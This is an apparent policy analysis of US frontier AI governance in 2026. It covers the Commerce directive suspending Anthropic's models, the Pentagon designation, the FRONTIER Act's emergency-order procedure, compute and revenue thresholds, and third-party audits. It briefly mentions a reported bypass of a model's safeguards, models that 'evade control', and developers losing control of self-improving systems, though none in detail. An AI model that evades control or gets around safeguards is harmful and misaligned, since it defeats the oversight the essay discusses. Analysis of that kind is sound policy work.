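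Ten days later the Commerce Department used a statute written for another purpose to send Anthropic an export-control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer, and it did so that day. The directive threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

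Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique exposed minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Its account calls for some caution because it had a great deal of revenue at stake. Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

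OpenAI changed its plans and on June 26 released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. It said officials had asked for the limit. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, connects these events and argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes the same events as an involuntary preapproval system.

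The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are one person's view.) Developers therefore face the delay of a licence without a published standard to meet or a right of appeal. The public can't tell whether the reviews make anyone safer.

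### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. It had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which lets officials keep its products out of military work.

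Courts have split over whether the government can designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

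The government has power over Anthropic. It removed two products from the market within hours and damaged the company's standing with a major customer. But neither action rested on a public safety standard that applied equally to Anthropic's competitors. The Pentagon's designation punished Anthropic for asking for limits on dangerous uses, which gives other developers a reason not to ask. Under the designation, a developer's control over its models also counts as a danger, whereas safety proposals usually require it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July, would require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). A military buyer can reasonably worry that a supplier might switch off its software in a war, but that is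 a question about contracts and has little bearing on whether the model is safe for everyone else.

Officials can also use this discretion for purposes unrelated to safety. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to block a developer's revenue can extract concessions, including on speech. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a new model before an election. Both scenarios are hypothetical, but an unpublished framework would not reveal such a deal. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the result as a "shadow AI policy" of interventions aimed at particular companies.

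In June, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A large company would prefer predictable rules, but the same rules would also protect the public from an administration that was lenient with a favoured developer, provided that someone could force officials to apply them.

### The bills in Congress

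Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. These terms come from Reuters's anonymous sources, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The senators had published no text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should test the models.

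That month, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate asking Congress to have the government set binding standards, arguing that companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety" (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026).

The House has a more detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It began as part of a long draft called the Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. The draft drew criticism mainly because it would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July the two introduced its core as a stand-alone bill. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, and the Foundation for American Innovation both describe this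 history.

The FRONTIER Act would require large frontier developers to register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and publish a safety framework, with further duties for the very largest, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The bill would license only the private organisations that assess developers, not the models themselves. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

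On November 19, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. It combines safety frameworks and incident reports with civil penalties, an outside check on companies' work, and emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents the act as a minimum that states could exceed. The sponsors had not yet introduced the bill and were still asking for comments on the text. Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

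### How an emergency order would work

Of these powers, only the one in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a full public text. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

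1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger can't wait.

2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, must show the developer the information behind the order, and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it.

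3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. To continue the ban, the Secretary must by then issue a final order, with a written finding that gives the facts and reasons.

4. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals, but must make a new finding on current facts each time.

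5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court can set it aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Filing the case does not suspend the order.

The deadlines give a developer a reason to act quickly. If it requests a hearing on day a and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, the provisional order ends on day

min(45, a + 37)

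A developer that applies on day 1 is free by day 38 unless it receives a final order, while one that waits until day 10 can be shut down until day 45. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to up to 10 years in prison.

The Secretary has a light burden of proof. The bill leaves "adequate evidence" undefined, and in American government contracting the same phrase means little more than a reasonable belief. The hearing officer would answer to the Secretary who issued the order. The bill also defines an imminent catastrophic risk loosely, as a "present or impending" one, so a government lawyer could argue that the risk is present today even if the disaster is years away.

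Courts also could not review a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until the Secretary had issued a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, that review would never happen, although the bill bars a second provisional order on the same facts. The restrictions on Anthropic in June lasted 18 days, short enough to fit within a provisional order. Under the bill, the company would have gained a written explanation and a right to a hearing, and Congress would have received the order within three days. The public might have learned nothing, because the Secretary has to publish only final orders, renewals and rescissions.

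### The only federal route

The bill would make these orders the only way any federal official, including the president, could limit a frontier developer's work on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use another law for that purpose unless it expressly referred to this section of the bill. An action that broke this rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue.

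Compared with the events of June, this favours the developer, but it also benefits the public. It would replace secret negotiation with deadlines, written reasons and notice to Congress, and a later president could not discard it as easily as an executive order. It would also remove other federal checks. If Commerce hesitated to act against a dangerous model, the Department of Homeland Security could not use the power to step in that the AI Kill Switch Act would give it, unless Congress wrote that power to refer to this section.

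Whether the exclusivity clause applies depends on the reason officials give for acting. It covers any action taken even "in substantial part" because of imminent catastrophic risk, so a court could examine whether the stated reason was a pretext. But an administration that cited foreign access or military procurement could still use export controls or a supply-chain designation. The clause would probably have given Anthropic an argument against the June directive, but a much weaker one against the Pentagon.

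Nobody outside the government could start the process of issuing an order. Licensed assessors would have to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary could decline to act. The reports to Congress would have to cover the orders issued but not the referrals refused. The Secretary would have to consult the new Under Secretary but wouldn't need the Under Secretary's agreement, and the president appoints and can dismiss the Secretary. The FDA's veto grew strong partly because career scientists used it and had reputations to protect. Altman's 2023 proposal for a separate AI agency, whatever its motive, would have created a body that could develop in the same way.

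### Refusals and open-weight models

Supporters of licensing argue that developers will change their conduct only if someone can refuse them permission. The FDA's influence on drug companies supports this, and so do the events of June 2026, when OpenAI narrowed a major release two weeks after Commerce acted against a competitor, probably with that example in mind. But Commerce had no licensing law. A credible threat to block a particular model was enough to change when OpenAI released its product and to whom, though whether the threat made the model safer is unknown.

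So there is a stronger case that developers respond to a power to refuse than that they need a licence. The case for a licence has to rest on harms that an order would come too late to prevent, and harms from open-weight models are the clearest example. Commerce could remove Fable 5 from use because the model ran on servers Anthropic controlled. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and no order can recall the copies.

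Licensing would also do the most damage to competition here. A licence that applied only above a high compute threshold would spare most start-ups, which never train models that large, but it could still exclude an open-weight challenger of any size. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by pointing to safeguards that included monitoring, keeping customers' data for 30 days and quickly shutting down attacks. If an agency made those safeguards conditions of a licence, a developer that published its weights could not meet them, because the model would run on other people's computers. Lower fees and exemptions for small companies would not help. The leading closed developers would no longer compete with models that customers can run without a developer's permission.

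For weights, the equivalent of the FCC's standards for telephone equipment would be a test of the model itself, including how dangerous it becomes after someone removes its safeguards. Any developer could openly release a model that passed. The test would still restrict American developers more than foreign ones. Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI already publish weights, and American officials can't license what they release from China. If those officials refused a licence, an American model might stay off the internet while a similar Chinese one remained available, which is Kapoor and Narayanan's main practical objection. Licensing would still gain time when the American model was clearly ahead.

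The FRONTIER Act would address copying only in part. By default, an emergency order would cover modified versions of a banned model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone with no ties to the developer who had downloaded the weights before the order would be free to keep using them.

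The Secretary could stop weights from getting out by acting before release, since an order can cover training and internal use, but would need advance warning. The bill lets a developer publish its report on a new frontier model as late as the day it deploys the model, so officials might not find out until the weights are online. A compulsory notice period before anyone published the weights of a model above the threshold, with access for government testers, would give officials time to act. If the testers found nothing, the developer could publish after a few weeks' delay instead of waiting indefinitely for permission.

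## Thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could apply only to frontier models, which the bill defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers). The European Union and three American states already use similar thresholds to decide which developers owe safety duties. A threshold that is too low subjects newcomers to rules meant for the largest companies, while one that is too high leaves officials with no power over some dangerous developers, however strong the rest of the law is.

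### Four laws and a bill

The Biden administration introduced the 10^26 threshold in an executive order in 2023, when no model on the market had crossed it. The number has no strong technical basis, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026).

| Law | Training compute | Money test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 | None | In force |
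| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Same as California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Above 10^26 | Same as California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Above 10^26 | Two higher tiers based on revenue and AI spending | Introduced in the House |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whatever the company's size. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it considers the model as capable as the most advanced ones.

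California requires every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a report on each new frontier model and to report serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, which is a plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. New York's law originally covered some smaller models that learn by imitating a larger one, and it set a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's wording. Illinois uses the same thresholds and also requires yearly outside audits of the large developers.

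Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and the House sent it to two committees in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The act has three tiers, and each higher tier includes the duties of the tiers below it.

- A *frontier developer* is any company that has trained a model above 10^26 operations or has started to. It must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
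- A *large frontier developer* has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It must publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, register with the Commerce Department and report every three months on the risks of using its models internally.
- A *very large frontier developer* has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. It must also hire an organisation licensed by Commerce to keep assessing its safety measures.

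The money tests are lower than they look because they cover 36 months. Revenue of $50 million over three years is about $17 million a year, far below California's $500 million threshold. But the long window also delays the top tier for fast-growing companies. A company whose sales jumped from nothing to $300 million a month would take 17 months to pass $5 billion.

### Four developers under the FRONTIER Act

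Developers can estimate the training compute of a standard language model, in which every parameter works on every piece of text, with a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × T

C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and T the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the American threshold. Training one with 100 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^25.

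The four developers below are invented. The money columns cover the past three years.

| Developer | Training compute | Revenue | AI spending | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader | 10^27 | $60 billion | $50 billion | Very large |
| Research laboratory | 3 × 10^26 | $20 million | $3 billion | Lowest |
| Open-weight imitator | 3 × 10^25 | $40 million | $200 million | Not covered |
| Adapter of another company's model | 10^24, added to a model that took 2 × 10^26 | $300 million | $100 million | Lowest or not covered |

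The market leader must meet every duty in the bill and can easily afford to. The maximum penalty for most violations is $1 million a day, so a violation lasting a year would cost the leader up to $365 million, less than 2 per cent of its average annual revenue.

The research laboratory has spent three times as much as the large tier requires, but the higher tiers also have a revenue threshold, which it doesn't meet. If it never releases its model to customers, it doesn't have to publish a report on the model either. It must report critical safety incidents, and the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order against it, but it doesn't have to send officials regular information about its models. It would have to publish a framework, register and hire an auditor only after its revenue passed the threshold, though its model might have been just as dangerous before.

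The test includes spending because the June draft based its heavier duties on revenue alone, so a laboratory funded by investors could avoid them. The FRONTIER Act narrows that gap but does not close it. Its text, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, does not define gross revenue. If interest counts, a laboratory with $1 billion in the bank at 4 per cent would earn $40 million a year and soon cross the revenue threshold unintentionally.

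Replacing "and" with "or" would be a clearer fix. But with the bill's present figures, this would also cover a start-up that trained one model above the compute line and sold $17 million of services a year, so the revenue figure would have to rise too. Anthropic (2026) proposed such a test in June. It would cover a developer of models trained with more than 10^25 operations if the developer earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. If the research laboratory spent its $3 billion over two years, this test would cover it.

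The imitator used distillation, in which a developer collects a large model's answers to millions of questions and trains a smaller model to reproduce them. The smaller model acquires much of the larger one's behaviour without a repeat of the costly training that produced it. Because the bill counts only the compute that went into the imitator's own model, 3 × 10^25 operations, the imitator has no duties under it, and the Secretary could not issue an emergency order against the company. Under the EU AI Act, the same company would have to notify the Commission and either accept the duties or argue that its model is well behind the best.

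The market leader could use this gap too. Developers often sell a smaller, cheaper version of their best model, and they don't have to publish a report on it if they make it by distillation with fewer than 10^26 operations. They can also shrink a model by deleting some of its parameters (pruning) or storing them less precisely (quantization), but those methods change the large model itself, so its original compute would probably still count. Two small models with similar abilities could therefore face different rules depending on how developers made them.

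Whether the adapter is a frontier developer depends on how a court reads one sentence of the bill, which counts towards a model's total both "the original training run" and any substantial modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If the whole total counts, the adapted model took 2.01 × 10^26 operations and the adapter is a frontier developer, even though it contributed only 0.5 per cent of them. If a company must itself have used more than 10^26 operations, the adapter is far below the threshold. The bill's definition of a frontier developer favours the second reading, because it refers to training a model "using a quantity" of compute above the threshold.

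The second reading is better for small companies, which often build on open-weight models. But it leaves a gap if one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 3 × 10^25, because the finished model exceeds the threshold but neither company does. The Commission's guidelines to the EU AI Act are clearer about modifications. They generally treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, so a company that makes a small change would have no provider obligations.

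The money tests also count the revenue and spending of a developer's affiliates, so a large company shouldn't avoid them by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. But the definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary". This is probably a drafting mistake, but it could let a company argue that a subsidiary it owns directly doesn't count.

### Will the lines catch start-ups?

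The computer scientist Andrew Ng objected to the computing threshold in the 2023 executive order because computing gets cheaper every year. Start-ups will eventually be able to afford training runs that only the largest companies can afford today, so a fixed threshold will gradually cover companies that can't pay for lawyers and auditors. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, became the first model to pass the order's threshold of 10^26 operations in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI, whose forecast the Center for Data Innovation cites, expects roughly 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it will cover more models.

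These forecasts count models, though, and one company may release several a year. The bill's sponsors expect few companies to carry its heavier duties. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said it focuses on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's financial thresholds make that plausible, because a start-up that crossed the 10^26 computing threshold in 2030 would have to provide a report with each frontier model and give notice of serious incidents, but would need an audit only if it had also spent $1 billion.

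David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has revived the objection against a bill that Anthropic drafted. In October he wrote that the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on November 30 he argued that richer laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small ones. He noted that leading models now use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

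*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of federal affairs described the draft as a translation of the company's June proposal into legislative language. Under that proposal, Sacks's prediction is hard to defend. Most start-ups neither earn $500 million a year from AI nor spend $1 billion on research, and the proposal would raise the revenue threshold with inflation. Anthropic had also already raised that threshold, which helps newcomers. In an earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, it suggested around $100 million, alongside a similar spending test, and asked start-ups for their views.

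Sacks has a stronger case against a law with a compute threshold but no revenue or spending threshold, like the EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk. Those rules treat a 50-person company that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 floating-point operations the same way as Google, unless the company can rebut the presumption of systemic risk. He also has a point about the distant future. AI revenue is growing much faster than prices, so adjusting the $500 million threshold for inflation would not stop it from reaching many more companies if AI became part of most software. But a company with that much AI revenue could afford a safety report, and the compute threshold would still exclude it if it didn't train large models.

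Small companies can also bear costs from a law that exempts them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the $500 million revenue thresholds in California and New York spare small companies, but start-ups dispute that the exemptions protect them from higher compliance costs, according to Lawfare. One cause could be customers who demand safety documents from exempt suppliers, as with Europe's privacy law.

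### Dangerous models below the line

While cheaper computing pushes more developers over a fixed line, better training methods let developers reach the same abilities below it. Let C₀ be the compute that a given ability requires today, and suppose the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the ability requires

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

If the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A few weeks later, the number will fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25. If 10^26 operations marks a dangerous level of ability today, a threshold fixed there will be about nine times too high in two years.

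Training compute is also a poorer guide to a model's ability than it was in 2023. Newer reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, so much of their computing happens each time someone asks a question. Users can often get better results from the same model by paying for more of this computing, but none of it counts towards the legal total because it takes place after training.

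The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Anthropic also concedes that a capability threshold may eventually make more sense. Such a threshold would cover imitators, since a small model that could help someone build a weapon would count however its developer trained it.

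A threshold based on what a model can do requires someone to test the model first, but testing is one of the duties that the threshold is supposed to trigger. If developers run the first tests, they will largely decide whether the law applies to them. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, and an official can check the figure against records of the chips used. Compute therefore works better as a first filter than as a final judgment. A law could presume that models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations pose systemic risk, as the EU does, and also let a public agency designate a smaller model after testing it.

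Defining the frontier by comparison with the best models has a different weakness, which is that a model can drop out of coverage without becoming any less dangerous. If a rule covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run, and that run used 10^27 operations, the threshold is 10^26. When the largest run reaches 10^28, the threshold rises to 10^27 and the rule no longer covers a model trained with 5 × 10^26. This keeps the number of covered models small, which suits start-ups and regulators. But dropping the older model is reasonable only if society has meanwhile become better at withstanding what it can do, for instance by fixing the software flaws it could exploit.

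### Regulating companies instead of models

Any threshold that separates some models from others is awkward, so a law could instead apply to companies that spend a great deal on developing AI, whatever the size of each model. Banking law already does something similar by supervising the whole business of a bank more strictly once its assets pass a threshold.

Some dangers also come more from how a company operates than from any one model. A thief who steals a model's weights exploits the developer's security, and a developer that lets its models write and test new models may lose control long before it releases anything. An inspector who looked only at products on sale would miss both. A company would also find it harder to keep its total spending under a threshold than to keep a single training run under one. If the market leader replaced one large model with ten distilled ones, its spending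 would hardly change, so a rule based on company spending would still apply.

A company-based rule would also burden newcomers less. A university or start-up that trained one unusually large model would be exempt. A rich laboratory with no sales would still be covered if the threshold were based on spending alone. Most of the evidence would come from the company's accounts, though officials would need rules for dividing shared costs between AI and other activities. The FRONTIER Act's definition of AI spending covers development, training, security and evaluation, regardless of how a company records the costs.

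The imitator is the strongest argument against a law that covers only large companies. It has spent $200 million in three years, so any test aimed at the largest companies would miss it, and its open-weight model can spread to anyone. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous regardless of who made it or what else that company does. A law limited to large companies would also become weaker as imitation became cheaper.

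The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. Its lowest tier depends on the model, and its higher tiers cover the company's governance and internal use of AI. This division is sensible because it gives the heaviest duties to the companies that can afford them, but the example of the research laboratory shows the flaw in how the bill carries it out. A spending test on its own would suit the large tier better, since spending $1 billion is a better sign of frontier work than having customers.

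### Who may move the line

Every fixed threshold becomes outdated, so the power to change it matters almost as much as where it is first set. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can raise or lower the compute threshold and must consider improvements in algorithms and hardware. The European Parliament and the member states can block its amendment. California's law requires a yearly review of its definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

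The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security issue regulations to raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not to lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, decide "whether an increase is warranted" and publish the reasons.

The one-way rule has a reasonable purpose. It prevents an agency from gradually extending its authority to small companies, as Ng and Sacks fear, and leaves that decision to Congress. Officials could still correct the threshold if it began to cover harmless models.

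But the bill also tells the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the developers who present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If the Under Secretary concluded in 2028 that a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could help an amateur make a biological weapon, they could publish the finding but could not bring the model under the law. Congress would have to amend the statute while the model was already in use.

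If the Under Secretary raised the compute line to 10^27, a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would no longer be a frontier model. Its developer would not have to report on it, and the Secretary could not issue an emergency order against it. States might be unable to regulate such models themselves, because the bill would displace state laws on the same subjects, according to Rep. Lori Trahan. It is unclear whether a later Under Secretary could reverse the increase, since repealing the regulation would lower the line.

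The industry has good reason to ask for higher thresholds. Banks needed a vote in Congress to raise their main threshold in 2018, but AI companies would need to persuade only one official, an Under Secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. The Under Secretary would have to propose the change publicly and consider comments, and a court could strike down an unreasonable increase. But a person who thought the new threshold too high would struggle to bring a case, because American courts usually require a plaintiff to show a particular injury, and the risk of a catastrophe falls on everyone.

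Congress could let the compute threshold move both up and down without exposing start-ups to much risk. It could let the Under Secretary lower the threshold only for developers that spend more than a set amount, or designate a particular smaller model after government testers found that it had a dangerous ability. Either power would cover some of the models that the present bill misses, and neither would subject a company to an audit merely because computing had become cheaper.

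## Outside audits of AI developers

Thresholds determine which developers have safety duties, but someone still has to check whether those developers perform them. Few governments have the staff to inspect an AI company, so several laws and bills rely on outside auditors, usually private organisations that the developer hires. These audits can give the public power over a developer or give the developer a certificate to show its critics, depending largely on what the auditor may examine and who chose the auditor.

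### What an auditor can check

People use the word "audit" for four quite different jobs.

| Type of audit | Question | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | Has the developer published what the law requires? | Public documents |
| Compliance | Has the developer followed its own safety framework? | Internal records, test results, interviews with staff |
| Model | What can the model do, and do its safeguards work? | The model before release, including a version without safeguards |
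| Adequacy | Is the remaining risk acceptable? | All of the above, plus the developer's security and internal uses of AI |

Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A paperwork audit would confirm only that the framework exists. A compliance auditor would look for the test results, check that the developer tested the version it released, and ask who saw the results before the release, but would not assess the quality of the test.

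Compliance audits can also reward developers for making vague commitments, because a promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise to run a specific test by a specific date.

If an evaluator can test only the version of a model that customers get, and the model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacks the skill or is declining to use it. This matters because someone may later find a way around the refusals. The evaluator therefore needs a version without safeguards, and enough time with it before release to find out what it can do. Even then, it is much easier to prove that a model has a dangerous ability than to prove that it lacks one.

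The quality of the developer's records limits every audit that goes beyond public documents, because an auditor who arrives a year after a release can't reconstruct a decision that nobody wrote down. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, an opinion article for an accountants' magazine, Germer (2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time.

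### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to hire auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many industrial plants to choose and pay a private auditor, who measured their pollution and reported to the state regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment involving 473 plants, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

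About half of the plants kept the old system. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the others and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Other technicians then repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their reports were.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59 per cent. They often reported readings just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. The average reduction was modest, but it happened without any change to the pollution limits. The plants presumably expected the regulator to act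 on honest reports, so the same reform would do less where the regulator had no power to punish.

Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment can't show whether random assignment, the common pool, the repeat measurements or paying for accuracy mattered most. Pollution is also easier to audit than AI. A second technician can measure the same chimney's emissions and get a comparable number. A second evaluator could similarly rerun a test of a model's hacking skills, but could not so easily check a judgment that a company's safety culture was adequate. The case for assigning auditors and paying them from a pool applies to AI better than the case for repeat measurements does.

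### New York City's hiring algorithms

New York City tried audits of AI in a market where thousands of companies might need them. Its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, using the ratio

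I = s / s_max

Here s is the selection rate for one group and s_max is the highest rate for any group. If a tool advances 40 per cent of men and 28 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 is often treated as a warning sign in American discrimination cases, but Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool that scores badly.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and co-authors had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. These numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer that publishes nothing may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may be ignoring the law, and outsiders can't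 tell which. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse results chose not to publish.

The city agency responsible for the law did little to check whether companies complied. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office reported that the agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency had also received only two complaints about these tools in two years, which isn't surprising, since rejected candidates rarely know that software made the decision.

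Laws on frontier AI make it harder for developers to exempt themselves, because officials can check their revenue and training compute. But a developer that writes its own framework still has some of the same discretion, because it chooses the standards the auditor will apply.

### Audit duties for frontier developers

Illinois passed the first American state law to require audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A bill published by the New York State Senate would require each large developer to hire an unaffiliated verifier every year to assess whether the developer complies with its own framework.

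Companies can sign the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The code's safety chapter calls for qualified independent evaluators to test signatories' most capable models.

| Scheme | Who must have an audit | What the outsider judges | Who chooses the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, from January 2028 | Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks | The developer |
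| EU code of practice | Companies that signed the safety chapter | The model's dangerous abilities | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the developer's framework | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Very large frontier developers | Whether safety measures are adequate | The developer, from a licensed list (July text) |

The EU code comes closest to requiring an outside test of the model itself, but it has two exceptions. A developer can skip outside testing if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe. It can also skip it if it searches early for evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is a sensible response to a shortage of evaluators, but it gives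 developers little reason to help end it. The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

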